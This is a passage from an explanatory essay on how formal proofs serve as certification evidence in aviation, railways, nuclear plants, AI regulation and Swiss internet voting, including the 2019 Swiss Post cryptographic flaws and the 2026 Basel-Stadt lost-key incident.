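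The current version, DO-178C, came with RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (DO-333, 2011). DO-333 explains when a proof can count as evidence and what else the applicant must then show. NASA's *DO-333 case studies*, which Boeing and Rockwell Collins carried out, give worked examples for applicants and certification authorities.

Under DO-178, engineers turn the aircraft's requirements into high-level software requirements, then low-level requirements for each small piece of code, then source code, and finally the executable program. They have to verify every step. The table below draws on *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) and *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues), which describes a 2010 draft of the supplement.

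| Usual evidence | Can a proof replace it? |
|---|---|
| Reviews of whether requirements and code are consistent | Yes, if someone also reviews the formal version against the original wording |
| Tests of each piece of code against its low-level requirements | Yes, if what engineers prove about the source code still holds for the executable |
| Tests with abnormal inputs | Yes, on the same condition |
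| Measurements of how much of the code the tests ran | Yes, together with three further checks |
| Tests of the software on the real hardware | No |

The measurements in the fourth row are called *structural coverage*. Suppose the crossing's controller has the line "if someone has pressed the button and the car light is red, turn the walker light green". For Level A software, tests must show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. If the tests for all the requirements never run some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

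A proof doesn't run the program, so it has no structural coverage. DO-333 therefore requires four other things:

1. The proof covers each requirement completely, and the applicant has justified every assumption.
2. The set of requirements is complete, so every input has a specified output.
3. The outputs depend only on the inputs that they should depend on.
4. The program contains no code without a requirement behind it. People have to check this by review, because no practical tool finds all such code.

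A tool can do part of the second check. If the requirements say that the controller must give pedestrians a green light after more than 90 seconds and keep them waiting after less than 90, software can report that they don't cover a wait of exactly 90 seconds. But it can't report that they overlook a pedestrian who is still halfway across when the light changes. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't detect missing requirements in general. In the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, an applicant who couldn't show completeness had to go back to measuring structural coverage.

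DO-178C also rules out unsound tools. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that a tool must go through *tool qualification* if it automates, reduces or eliminates a process and nobody verifies its output. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes how Airbus qualified its tools under the older standard by running each one on a representative set of cases and checking that it gave the expected results. So although the proof covers every input to the aircraft's program, confidence in the tool comes from testing it on some cases. A separate proof checker would reduce this dependence by verifying the prover's output.

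### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus began to use proofs in place of some tests in 2002, nine years before DO-333. Moy and Ledinot report that the company used this method, which it calls *unit proof*, on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. An engineer writes the low-level requirements as formulas while designing the software. A programmer then writes the code in C, and a tool tries to prove that each function satisfies its formulas.

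In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018) work through a real function that reads two bits in a chip's status register to report whether the chip has finished transferring data.

| Busy bit | Error bit | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | "Busy" |
| 0 | 1 | "Transfer error" |
| 0 | 0 | "OK" |

The function must also read the register exactly once, presumably because the chip could change the bits between two reads. The three rows cover every possibility without overlapping, so the requirements for this function are complete in the sense of DO-333. The tool proved the C code correct without human help.

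However, the engineers took the positions of the two bits from the chip's data sheet. If the data sheet were wrong, the design and the code could both use the wrong bit, and the proof would still succeed. A test on the real chip could reveal the mistake. Souyris and colleagues give another reason to keep hardware tests. A new aircraft often has new computers as well as new software, so the software tests also find faults in the computers. A company that cut those tests would find the faults later.

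Airbus also has to show that what it proved about the source code still holds after compilation. At first its engineers did this by analysing the compiled code. By 2018, the company was moving to CompCert, a compiler proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source code does.

#### Costs

Verification accounted for about 70% of the cost of developing this kind of software at Airbus in 2018. Brahmi and colleagues estimated that unit proof could handle about 90% of the code, and that about 90% of the proofs were automatic once people had supplied some facts about the loops. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75% but missed that target. The team expected to save 50%, though it had no firm measurements yet.

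Dassault Aviation, which makes business jets, tried using formal verification to show that its flight control software copes with abnormal inputs. Moy and Ledinot report that an expert needed about a month to set up the analysis, while manual checking took about a month for each release. Over ten releases, the manual work would take about ten months and the automated analysis not much more than one, unless a large change to the software forced the expert to start again.

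#### The limits of a good record

Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. They added that errors in aircraft already in service tend to be in the requirements. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fit this pattern. The flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor, and its requirements allowed it to act on that sensor alone. A proof that the code met those requirements would have succeeded. DO-178 concerns verification, so an aviation authority has to judge the requirements separately.

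### Railways, reactors and secure products

The European railway software standard EN 50128 bases how strongly it recommends a method on how dangerous a failure would be. It "highly recommends" formal methods for the two most critical levels and recommends them for the two below. A company may use other approved techniques instead. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023.

Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains, is the best-known railway example. Its developers used the *B method*, in which engineers start with an abstract specification and add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new version still satisfies the previous one. The last version is close enough to a program that software can translate it into code. The B method therefore produces code from the specification, whereas Airbus verifies code that a programmer has already written. For line 14,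 the engineers wrote about 115,000 lines of B, proved about 27,800 statements and generated about 86,000 lines of Ada code. They did not unit-test this code, and later testing and the first years of service revealed no bugs in it.

That is an excellent result, but it comes from a metro, where engineers control the track, trains and signals. The method also hasn't become routine in other industries. In *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods*, Lecomte (2020) still calls industrial uses of formal methods exceptions, and attributes this to a lack of understanding, untrained staff and the difficulty of fitting the methods into existing ways of working.

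In the late 1980s, the Canadian nuclear regulator wasn't convinced that the software for two emergency shutdown systems at the Darlington power station in Ontario was safe. The two systems were independent, and their software had already been written when the regulator demanded mathematical evidence. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, one team wrote the requirements as tables, another wrote tables of what the code actually did, and a third showed that the tables agreed. They did this by hand, without a proof checker. The regulator allowed the station to start up in 1990 but required the owner to redesign the software later, because it would be hard to change safely. The proof applied to the current version and didn't show whether engineers could maintain the program for decades.

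For security products, governments use the *Common Criteria*, an international scheme with seven assurance levels. Level 6 requires a formal model of the product's security policy, and level 7 also requires a formal description of what the product does and of its overall design. Neither level requires a proof about the code, so the seL4 proofs go further than level 7 in this respect. A certificate covers only the threats and parts of the product that the developer lists in a document called the *security target*. A buyer who sees "level 7" should read that document, because the level indicates how closely the evaluators looked, and a product could reach it for one narrow function.

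### The VIPER dispute

In the 1980s, researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed a microprocessor called VIPER for systems on which lives depend. They planned to prove that its circuit design matched a specification of what each instruction should do. The two were too far apart to connect with a single proof, so the researchers described the chip at four levels of detail and tried to link them with proofs. MacKenzie tells the story in *Knowing Machines*, and Brock and Hunt assess the evidence in a 1991 study for NASA, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

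| Step | Evidence by 1989 |
|---|---|
| From instructions to the stages of carrying each one out | A computer-checked proof |
| From instructions to a diagram of the chip's main parts | An incomplete proof |
| From the diagram to individual logic gates | Simulation of many cases, and an informal translation between two languages |
| From the gates to the physical chip | Outside any proof |

Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, did the proofs in the first two rows. A designer had worked out the first by hand in three weeks, while the computer-checked version took six months of work and more than a million steps. The second proof had passed seven million steps when Cohn concluded in 1988 that finishing it would take much more work.

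The specification had gaps too. Brock and Hunt found that it left out some of the situations in which the chip was supposed to stop, such as when the memory didn't respond in time. It also never defined what the result of an addition meant for positive and negative numbers, so a programmer couldn't use it to prove that a VIPER program correctly added −3 and 5.

#### What buyers heard

The ministry's researchers wrote in 1987 that they had used formal methods to prove that the gate-level designs conformed to the specification, although they said in the same paper that part of the proof was unfinished. Other literature from 1988 was less careful and promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" the specification. The technical press reported that mathematics had shown the chip to be free of design faults.

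Teknis, an early customer in Australia that was developing a control system for railway crossings, threatened legal action for misrepresentation in 1990 (Randell, 1990, *User Threatens Court Action over MoD Chip*). In January 1991, Charter Technologies, a small English firm that had bought a licence to sell VIPER technology, sued the ministry, alleging among other things that it had misrepresented VIPER as proved. The ministry contested this. Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

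#### Who was right

Brock and Hunt concluded that the evidence didn't support the claim that the chip's design had been proved correct down to the gates. In a foreword to their report, the project's leader, John Kershaw, accepted that the proof was incomplete but remained confident in the chip. By then nobody had found a bug in the chips, and his team had repeated the checks at gate level with a better method, which confirmed all of the newest design except some comparators that were too large for the method to handle.

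MacKenzie notes that mathematicians rarely write out every step of a proof, so some people thought Brock and Hunt's definition too strict. This is a fair point about mathematics, but it doesn't justify the advertising. Simulating selected cases isn't a proof, even under a looser definition, unless someone shows that the cases cover everything, and Brock and Hunt found no proof that they did.

It's less clear that the claim caused Charter's losses. VIPER was slow and simple, and customers preferred chips they already knew, even ones with known bugs. But for a regulator, the misdescription would have been serious even if the chip worked. If an authority had dropped the circuit tests because it believed a proof covered the gates, the gates would have had neither a proof nor tests. A table like the one above, with a row for each step and its evidence, would have prevented this misunderstanding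 in 1987.

### Putting a proof into an argument

An *assurance case* does this for a whole system. It is a structured argument that starts from a claim such as "this crossing is acceptably safe", divides it into smaller claims, and continues until each one rests on evidence that someone can inspect. For the crossing, it might contain these four:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The lights are never both green | A proof about the code, a check that the box contains that code, and tests of the wiring |
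| People have enough time to cross | Measured walking speeds on this street, including those of older people |
| Drivers stop at red | Observations of traffic, and a check that drivers can see the light |
| If something breaks, the lights switch to a safe state | Tests with deliberate faults |

The proof is one item of evidence for one of the four claims. Suppose an assessor judges that each claim has at most a 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 4%. If a proof removed all doubt about the first claim, that limit would fall to 3%. Another month of work on the proof would be worth less than a week spent measuring how fast people walk. The percentages are judgements, but the calculation shows why an authority shouldn't give most of its attention to the most mathematical part of a submission.

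Proofs fit well in assurance cases because the applicant has to say what each piece of evidence is for. DO-178 leaves most of that reasoning unstated. Souyris and colleagues describe its approach as confidence in a process, where a company that carries out all the required activities gets reasonable confidence in the software. A proof is evidence about the product itself, and it has an obvious place in an assurance case even where no standard gives credit for it.

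The weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to pass. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A public review in 2009 found that the writers of the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. A reader who sees the word "proved" could likewise assume that a system is safe and overlook a danger. A regulator can counter this by having someone independent write down how each claim could be false and asking the applicant to answer in writing.

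### How regulators treat AI

Formal methods work best when someone can trace each part of a program back to a requirement. In *No Trust without regulation!*, Terrier (2023) points out that engineers can do this for any value in a conventional program but generally can't for the values in a neural network. Terrier compares the position of formal methods in AI with their position in the 1980s, when prominent researchers thought that nobody would ever verify real programs. Standards for aircraft and railways now recommend formal verification. The comparison is encouraging for networks that control machines, because engineers can write the specification, but weaker for networks that recognise pedestrians, because nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like.

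The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied the question with Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment. Their 2023 report examines a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last. The properties it considers include local robustness, with the limits described earlier, and *monotonicity*, which means that if the signs of damage get worse and nothing else changes, the predicted life must not increase. Monotonicity is a better property for a regulator because it comes from how parts wear out, and a network that violates it is definitely wrong. Neither property makes the prediction accurate. A network that always answers "500 hours" satisfies both, so EASA would also need measurements from real parts.

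The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, also from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Suppliers can use it to state which property they want to prove, over which range of inputs, and how. It doesn't specify how robust a pedestrian detector must be, so a regulator who reads "assessed according to ISO/IEC 24029-2" learns about the method but not whether the result was good enough.

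The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It uses "robustness" broadly, to include coping with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and a proof of local robustness covers very little of this. The Act also requires risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release. Suppliers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but they don't have to provide a formal proof.

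European standards bodies have been writing detailed standards for the Act since 2023. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An international standard like ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't create that presumption by itself. A supplier can still include a proof in its technical documentation, but an assessor would have to weigh it without detailed rules like those in DO-333.

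Fisher and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody could turn the written standards for autonomous systems directly into specifications for a verification tool. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* adds that a requirement nobody can check gives no effective protection. It examines two checklists that public bodies use when buying AI and finds that experts still lack ways to check several of the items, including whether a technical objective matches the policy goal behind it.

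### Would "verification coverage" help a regulator?

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose a measure called *Verification Coverage* for AI systems. They argue that regulators shouldn't wait until someone can explain how a network works inside. Societies let surgeons operate without a theory of their brains, because there are examinations, supervision, liability and ways to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues want the same for each use of an AI system, and ask six questions about it:

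- Does real use stay within the uses that someone has authorised?
- Can anyone check the outputs?
- Does somebody monitor the system after release?
- Is a named party responsible?
- Can affected people get reasons and appeal?
- Are there fixed conditions for withdrawing the system?

Each of the six answers is 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the overall score is the lowest of them. A single 0 therefore makes the overall score 0, and the authority should withhold approval if it requires the missing item. This rule prevents a supplier from using excellent test results to make up for having no appeals process. If the answers were averaged, that supplier could still score five out of six, which would hide the problem.

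Konrad and colleagues cite a worrying result from a review of 692 AI medical devices that the American regulator had approved. Only 62 (9%) had documents containing a forward-looking study of how the device performs after release.

We can test the measure as we would test any property, by looking for a bad system that passes. Imagine a pedestrian detector that misses one person in ten. Its maker uses it only on authorised roads, publishes test results, monitors accidents, accepts responsibility, answers complaints and has written down when it would withdraw the product. The detector could get a yes on all six questions, because they cover whether these arrangements exist, not how well it detects pedestrians. Konrad and colleagues partly anticipate this by presenting the six items as necessary conditions and wanting the score to appear beside measures of what the system can do.

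Regulators can also learn very little from the single number about the systems they already deal with. Konrad and colleagues rate the existing rules in five areas, including medicine, credit and criminal justice, as high, medium or low on each question. Every area has at least one "low", so if "low" counts as 0, they all score 0, even though medicine has one low rating and criminal justice has four. A regulator would learn more from the six separate answers, which Konrad and colleagues also want suppliers to report first. Someone would still have to decide where "partly" becomes "yes", and the paper gives no thresholds.

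The name "verification coverage" is the biggest problem for a regulator assessing a proof. It sounds like the share of a system that engineers have proved, but clinical trials and institutional reviews also count as checks, so a product with no proof can get the same full marks on the question about checks as one with a complete proof of its code. An actual percentage of proved code would also be misleading. In the cryptographic library HACL\*, for example, users found most of the bugs in about 1% of the code. The six answers would be more useful alongside a table like VIPER's, which lists each step from the requirement to the device and the evidence for it.

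## Swiss internet voting, where the law requires proofs

Swiss law requires proofs before anyone can vote over the internet, whereas aviation authorities may accept a proof in place of some tests. Switzerland has run trials of internet voting since 2004 under the motto "security before speed", according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery, the government office that sets the rules. The trials are mainly for citizens abroad, whose postal votes often arrive too late. In early 2026, four of the 26 cantons (Switzerland's member states) were taking part, all using a system from Swiss Post, the national postal company.

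A voter needs to know that her vote was counted, and no one else should be able to find out how she voted. Observers can watch a paper ballot box but not the votes inside a computer, so the Swiss rules require proofs.

### How a voter checks her vote

The Swiss *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* requires *complete verifiability*, which means that any manipulation that falsifies the result must be detectable without giving up secrecy. This combines *individual verifiability*, which lets each voter check that the system registered her vote as she entered it, with *universal verifiability*, which lets auditors check that the result includes all the registered votes and no others.

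Individual verifiability works through *return codes*:

1. Before the vote, the canton generates random codes for each voter, one for each possible answer, and a printer puts them on a card that she receives by post. On her card, "yes" might be 4821 and "no" 9307.
2. She enters "yes" on her phone, which encrypts the answer and sends it.
3. Four separate computers, called *control components*, together work out the code for the encrypted answer without decrypting it.
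4. Her phone displays the code, and she compares it with the card. If it's wrong, she can stop, tell the canton and vote on paper.
5. If it's right, she confirms her vote. The control components register it and send a final code, which she also compares with the card.

If a virus on the phone changes her "yes" to "no", the control components send back 9307. To hide the change, the virus has to display 4821, which it has never seen. Guessing the four-digit code works about once in 10,000 attempts. The ordinance allows an attacker at most a 0.1% chance of faking this proof.

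The codes help only if voters check them. If a virus changes 100 votes and one voter in ten checks the codes, the chance that nobody notices is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. A voter who notices still has to report the problem, and the canton has to believe her. The final code proves that the system registered a vote, but not that the vote was counted.

Universal verifiability covers the steps after registration. Computers shuffle and re-encrypt the encrypted votes so that nobody can match a vote to a voter, then decrypt them. Each computer supplies zero-knowledge proofs that it neither swapped nor dropped a vote, and the auditors run a program that checks these proofs. An attacker who shifts the result by 0.1% must have at most a 1% chance of escaping detection. If that chance isn't negligible, the canton must be able to repeat the count with new proofs. Two independent proofs would reduce a 1%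 chance to 0.01%.

Universal verifiability, despite its name, leaves checking the count to auditors, who act on behalf of the canton in a process that others can observe. Germany's constitutional court, by contrast, requires that citizens be able to check an election without specialist knowledge.

### Whom the proofs may trust

The technical annex to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Verordnung der BK über die elektronische Stimmabgabe* (2022, in German) sets out in law which parts of the system a proof may assume to be honest (the trusted base). The proofs must hold even if an attacker controls everything else, including the central servers, many of the voters and any three of the four control components.

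| What the proof must show | May be trusted | May be under the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter can detect a changed vote | The set-up computer, the printer, one control component in four | The voter's device, the auditors and their tools |
| Auditors can detect a false count | One control component in four, one auditor, one of that auditor's tools | The voter's device, the set-up computer, the printer |
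| Votes stay secret | The set-up computer, the printer, the voter's device, one control component in four | The auditors and their tools |
| Nobody can vote in another person's name | The set-up computer, the printer, one control component in four | The voter's device, the auditors and their tools |

A reader who knows no cryptography can learn from this table that a virus on a phone can't secretly change a vote if the voter checks her codes. The virus can still see how she voted, because the proof of secrecy assumes the phone is trustworthy. If someone at the printer's gives the codes to the virus's author, checking them no longer protects her vote from being changed.

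The annex also states an exception to secrecy. The system doesn't have to keep votes secret if an attacker suppresses so many that the remaining ones are all "yes", which would reveal how those people voted.

Trusting one control component in four is a weak assumption only if the four are independent. If an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each one, independently of the others, the chance of controlling all four is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. An administrator who can log in to all four removes this protection. The annex therefore bars anyone with access to one control component from having access to another, and says that the components' hardware, operating systems and monitoring should differ as far as possible. Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026) reports that the telecoms company Swisscom will run part of the system from 2028, which would make the control components more independent if Swisscom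 takes over some of them.

The secrecy rules are stricter about who runs the components. If a private company operates a whole group of control components, none of them counts as trustworthy for secrecy. The canton must also operate, on its own premises, at least one component that holds part of the decryption key. This keeps Swiss Post from reading the votes, but it also makes the canton responsible for not losing its part of the key.

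### Two kinds of proof

The annex requires one symbolic and one cryptographic proof that the protocol meets these requirements. The *protocol* is the set of rules for who sends which message to whom, and what each computer does with it.

A *symbolic proof* assumes that encryption is perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. The attacker may still intercept the message, copy it or send it to someone else. A program such as ProVerif looks for any sequence of these actions that breaks a property, and it can often prove that none exists, for any number of voters.

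This kind of analysis is good at finding mistakes in the logic of a protocol. Suppose only Alice, Bob and an attacker vote. The attacker can't read Alice's encrypted vote, but submits a copy of it. Alice's choice now has at least two of the three votes, so the result reveals it without the attacker breaking any encryption. In 2011, Véronique Cortier and Ben Smyth described this flaw in the Helios voting system.

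A *cryptographic proof* treats messages as the numbers they are and assumes the attacker can run any program that finishes in a realistic time. It usually shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve. The annex names one such problem, decisional Diffie–Hellman, in which someone receives g, gᵃ and gᵇ in a suitable number system and has to tell gᵃᵇ from a random value. Nobody has proved that this is hard, and a large quantum computer would make it easy.

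Cryptographic proofs leave out less of reality than symbolic proofs do, but people usually write and check them by hand, so mistakes are more likely. A program can check every case in a symbolic proof, so it makes sense to demand both kinds.

Neither kind of proof has to cover the program that counts the votes. The ordinance treats the protocol as a model, without direct instructions for programmers. It requires the proofs to refer to the same protocol description that the developers work from, which prevents a common mismatch between what is proved and what developers are asked to build. People still have to read the code to check whether it follows that description.

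### The 2019 flaws

In February 2019, Swiss Post published the source code of a new version of its system, which it had bought from the Spanish company Scytl, and invited hackers to attack the system for four weeks. The new version added universal verifiability. On 12 March, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague announced that they had found a serious flaw by reading the code. Rolf Haenni and Thomas Haines had each found it independently.

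#### A trapdoor in the shuffle

A computer that shuffles votes has to prove that the same votes came out as went in. To do this, it commits to some numbers, receives a random challenge, and then answers questions about those numbers.

This system committed to a number m with a random key r by publishing g raised to the power m + tr. Nobody can work out the exponent from the published value, and nobody is supposed to know t. If t is 3, committing to 5 with the key 4 gives the exponent 5 + 3 × 4 = 17. Committing to 2 with the key 5 also gives 2 + 3 × 5 = 17, so someone who knows t, which cryptographers call a *trapdoor*, can open the same commitment to show either number.

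In Scytl's code, each shuffling computer generated these values for itself, and it didn't have to show that it had no knowledge of t. A dishonest one could cheat like this:

1. It replaces some of the encrypted votes with others.
2. It publishes commitments, as an honest computer would.
3. It receives the challenge and works out which numbers would make the checker's equations balance for the altered votes.
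4. It uses t to open its commitments to those numbers.

The auditors' program would accept the proof. In one version of the attack, the dishonest computer also needed the random numbers used to encrypt the votes it replaced, but infected phones could supply these.

Swiss Post replied that an attacker would need control of its secure computers and help from several insiders. This was true but a weak defence, because universal verifiability is meant to protect the count from insiders. Swiss Post also said that experts had identified the error in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it.

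#### A weak proof of decryption

Lewis, Pereira and Teague reported a second flaw later that month. An encrypted vote has two parts. The first is gᴿ, where R is a random number. The second is the vote multiplied by a mask that hides it, gˣᴿ, where x is the secret key. A computer that decrypts the vote removes the mask and must prove, without revealing x, that the mask it removed was gˣᴿ.

The proof is easier to follow with the exponents written as ordinary numbers, although the checker is given only powers of g. Let d be the exponent of the mask that the computer removed; d should equal xR.

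1. The computer picks a secret number a and commits itself to a and to b = aR.
2. It gets a challenge c from a hash.
3. It replies with z = a + cx.
4. The checker confirms that zR = b + cd, and that z fits the public key.

If x = 3 and R = 2, the right value of d is 6. With a = 2 and c = 6, b = 4 and z = 20, and the check gives 40 = 4 + 36. If the computer removes the wrong mask, with d = 5, the right-hand side is 4 + 30 = 34 and the check fails. Setting b = 10 would make the check pass, but the computer has to choose b before it knows c.

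This works only if the hash covers everything in the claim, and the developers had left gᴿ out of it. A dishonest computer could therefore choose d = 5 and b = 10, get c = 6 from the hash, calculate z = 20, and only then set R to (10 + 30)/20 = 2. The check would pass even though the mask was wrong. The computer could adjust R at this stage because it re-encrypted the votes before decrypting them.

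Removing the wrong mask turns a vote into nonsense, so an attacker could use this flaw to destroy votes but not to switch them to the other side. The nonsense votes might make the auditors suspicious.

A similar omission affected a proof that the voter's device produces. An infected phone could send an invalid vote, and the voter would still see the right return codes. This flaw was worse in practice because it also affected the older version, which four cantons were already using. Swiss Post withheld that version from the national vote in May 2019 and abandoned it in July.

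#### Why the earlier proofs missed them

Cortier, David Galindo and Mathieu Turuani had published a symbolic proof of the older version in 2018, covering vote secrecy and the return codes. Their theorem still holds because a symbolic model assumes that nobody can fake a zero-knowledge proof, and the flaws were in how Scytl had built those proofs.

A cryptographic proof does examine how such components work, but it normally assumes that nobody knows the trapdoor and that the hash covers the whole claim. Someone then has to check those assumptions against the code, as outsiders did within five weeks of the code's publication.

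### The redesign

Swiss Post took over development of the system. The government opened a consultation on revised rules in April 2021, and the new ordinance came into force on 1 July 2022. Cantons began using the redesigned system in June 2023.

Several of the new rules respond to what happened in 2019, when people had to register and accept conditions to download the code. Now anyone must be able to get it free, without registering, and in good time before a vote. They may run the code, change it and publish any flaws they find. The canton has to make sure that people who report useful security problems get paid. The text in force also requires evidence that the programs in use come from the published source code, a requirement missing from the draft in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance on Electronic Voting* (2021).

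The auditors' checking program must come from a different developer than the main system, unless it is open source, so that the two are unlikely to share a mistake.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery commissions independent examiners to review the protocol, the software, the infrastructure and its operation, and the protection against intruders. The authorities must publish the evidence, but they may withhold documents for reasons such as data protection. A canton needs a new authorisation for every ballot.

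The first examiners included Haines, Pereira and Teague, who had all found flaws in 2019. They reported that the documents had become much clearer, and that this had exposed problems that were already there. Other examinations cover daily operations. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* assesses Swiss Post's infrastructure and organisation against 124 criteria. Another examination with the same title, which followed release 1.4 of the software, covers how the four cantons run their side of the system.

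Swiss Post also invites hackers to attack the system every year. In 2026 they reported six weaknesses, none of them critical, and earned 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). One of the six was high-risk, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). This is mildly reassuring, but the test depends on who takes part, and Swiss Post announced the result itself. The system that hackers attacked in the 2019 test had a hole in its shuffle proof, which people found by reading the code.

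### The votes that nobody could open

On 5 March 2026, the canton of Basel-Stadt warned the Federal Chancellery that it might not be able to decrypt the electronic votes for a national referendum three days later. Voters had cast 2,048 electronic votes by the close of voting. About 10,300 of the canton's citizens abroad were eligible to vote online, and 30 voters with disabilities also voted online. Officials entered the right code for three USB sticks, but all three failed, according to a government spokesperson in Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026).

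The canton kept trying to open the ballot box and delayed its official result until 21 March, the last possible date, in case somebody succeeded. A voter abroad asked for another way to vote as soon as she heard about the problem, but the canton told her it was too late. The Federal Chancellery acknowledged that the loss violated the political rights of the people affected.

The 2,048 lost votes were less than 4% of those cast in the canton, too few to change the national results. In a closer vote, they could have overturned a majority of up to 2,047. Basel-Stadt suspended its trial until the end of December, and the public prosecutor opened criminal proceedings, as Briefly's *Swiss e-vote snafu leaves 2048 ballots unreadable* reports.

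#### Glitch or sabotage

In April, the top-ranked researcher in Swiss Post's bug bounty programme tried to reconstruct the failure from the published code and specification. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) reasons that voters could still cast votes and receive return codes, so the missing data must have been needed only for the count. The best candidate is the secret key of the canton's electoral board. The software calculates this key from the board members' passwords, which have 24 to 64 characters, and then wipes the passwords from the computer. If the only copies of the passwords were on the sticks, nobody could have guessed or recovered them.

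Secure USB sticks often erase themselves after several wrong PINs. According to the post, three sticks can't all fail at once by accident, and somebody with access to them probably entered wrong PINs repeatedly.

The account of the key is convincing, but the suspicion of sabotage is weaker. If each stick had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion times. But three sticks of the same model, prepared in the same way by the same people, could share a defect or a mistake. It's also uncertain what happened to the sticks. A member of the cantonal parliament pointed out that official statements were inconsistent about whether one stick or several had failed, and asked how the canton stored them and whether it had a backup.

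#### What the proofs didn't cover

None of this contradicts the proofs that the ordinance requires. Those proofs concern manipulation, secrecy and authentication, and no sign emerged that anybody had changed a vote, read one early or voted in someone else's name. An electronic ballot box that nobody can ever open satisfies all of these requirements, just as the do-nothing traffic controller satisfies "never both green". The missing property is a liveness property with a deadline, namely that the canton can count all valid votes before it has to publish the result.

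Elsewhere, the ordinance lists "accessibility and operability of the voting channel" as one of six security objectives that each canton must cover in a risk assessment, giving reasons why the remaining risk is small enough. That is a reasonable place for it, but it means that counting the votes, the most basic thing a voting system does, depends partly on a canton's judgement about its own equipment.

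The secrecy requirement makes this kind of failure more likely. Three corrupt control components together must not be able to read the votes, so decryption has to require the keys of all four. If any one key is lost and no copy exists, the votes can't be decrypted. A system that needed only three of the four keys would survive the loss of one, but three corrupt components could then read every vote. Backup copies help, but each copy gives an attacker another chance to steal the key, and copies on identical memory sticks may fail together.

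The affected voters had completed every step that individual verifiability requires. A voter who checked her final code had good evidence that the system had registered her vote correctly. The system had done so, but the canton then couldn't count the vote.

Officials stressed that the fault had nothing to do with Swiss Post's system. A critic in Swissinfo objected that human error is part of the system too, and the ordinance supports the critic. The sticks were part of the system under its definition, which covers all the software and infrastructure for an electronic vote, including hardware and equipment of any kind at every organisation involved.

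### What proofs, code and examiners added

The public has learned little directly from the proofs, since hardly anyone can read them. Their main public benefit is the list of trusted parts. Anyone writing a proof has to state whether the printer or the voter's phone may be dishonest. Because the list is in the ordinance, citizens can argue about it and ask, for example, why the proof of secrecy assumes that ordinary phones are trustworthy. The proofs probably also prevented some mistakes in the protocol, though nobody can count how many.

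Publishing the code did more to reveal flaws. It let people independent of Swiss Post find the 2019 errors before the new version counted any votes. Seven years later, it let a researcher with no access to Basel-Stadt's computers plausibly explain what was on the USB sticks. However, published code helps only when qualified people choose to read it. Recognising the trapdoor took experts in a narrow field, and Swiss Post's supplier had left it unfixed for two years after someone pointed it out.

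Examiners can inspect things that code readers can't, such as operations in a canton's offices. They had examined Basel-Stadt's operations before the sticks failed, so an examination doesn't guarantee that everything will work. The canton had also published its division of duties in the Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt's *E-Voting Basel-Stadt* (2025), which makes the head of electronic voting responsible for storing the hardware. Documents like this let the public ask a named office what went wrong, even if they don't show what happened to a particular stick.

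The two failures also differed in how easy they were to notice. In Basel-Stadt, everyone knew within days that 2,048 votes were missing. With the trapdoor in 2019, an insider could have changed votes and given the auditors a proof that passed. Proofs and expert readers are most valuable against this kind of failure, because nobody would have seen it otherwise. A canton could guard against a failure like Basel-Stadt's much more simply, by keeping copies of its key on sticks from different manufacturers and decrypting a test vote with each of them before voting opens, while people can still vote by post.

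## Telling the public what has been proved

In the German federal election of 2005, about two million people voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. A voter pressed a key on a panel laid out like a ballot paper, and the machine stored the vote electronically and counted it in the evening. A government laboratory had examined the machines, but the interior ministry refused to release the test reports, citing the company's secrets. Two citizens complained, and in March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that using the machines had violated the constitution.

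### What a citizen must be able to check

The court held that voters must be able to satisfy themselves that power was lawfully handed to parliament, rather than rely only on the government's duty to run the election properly. Any citizen must be able to check the essential steps of recording votes and working out the result, reliably and without expert knowledge.

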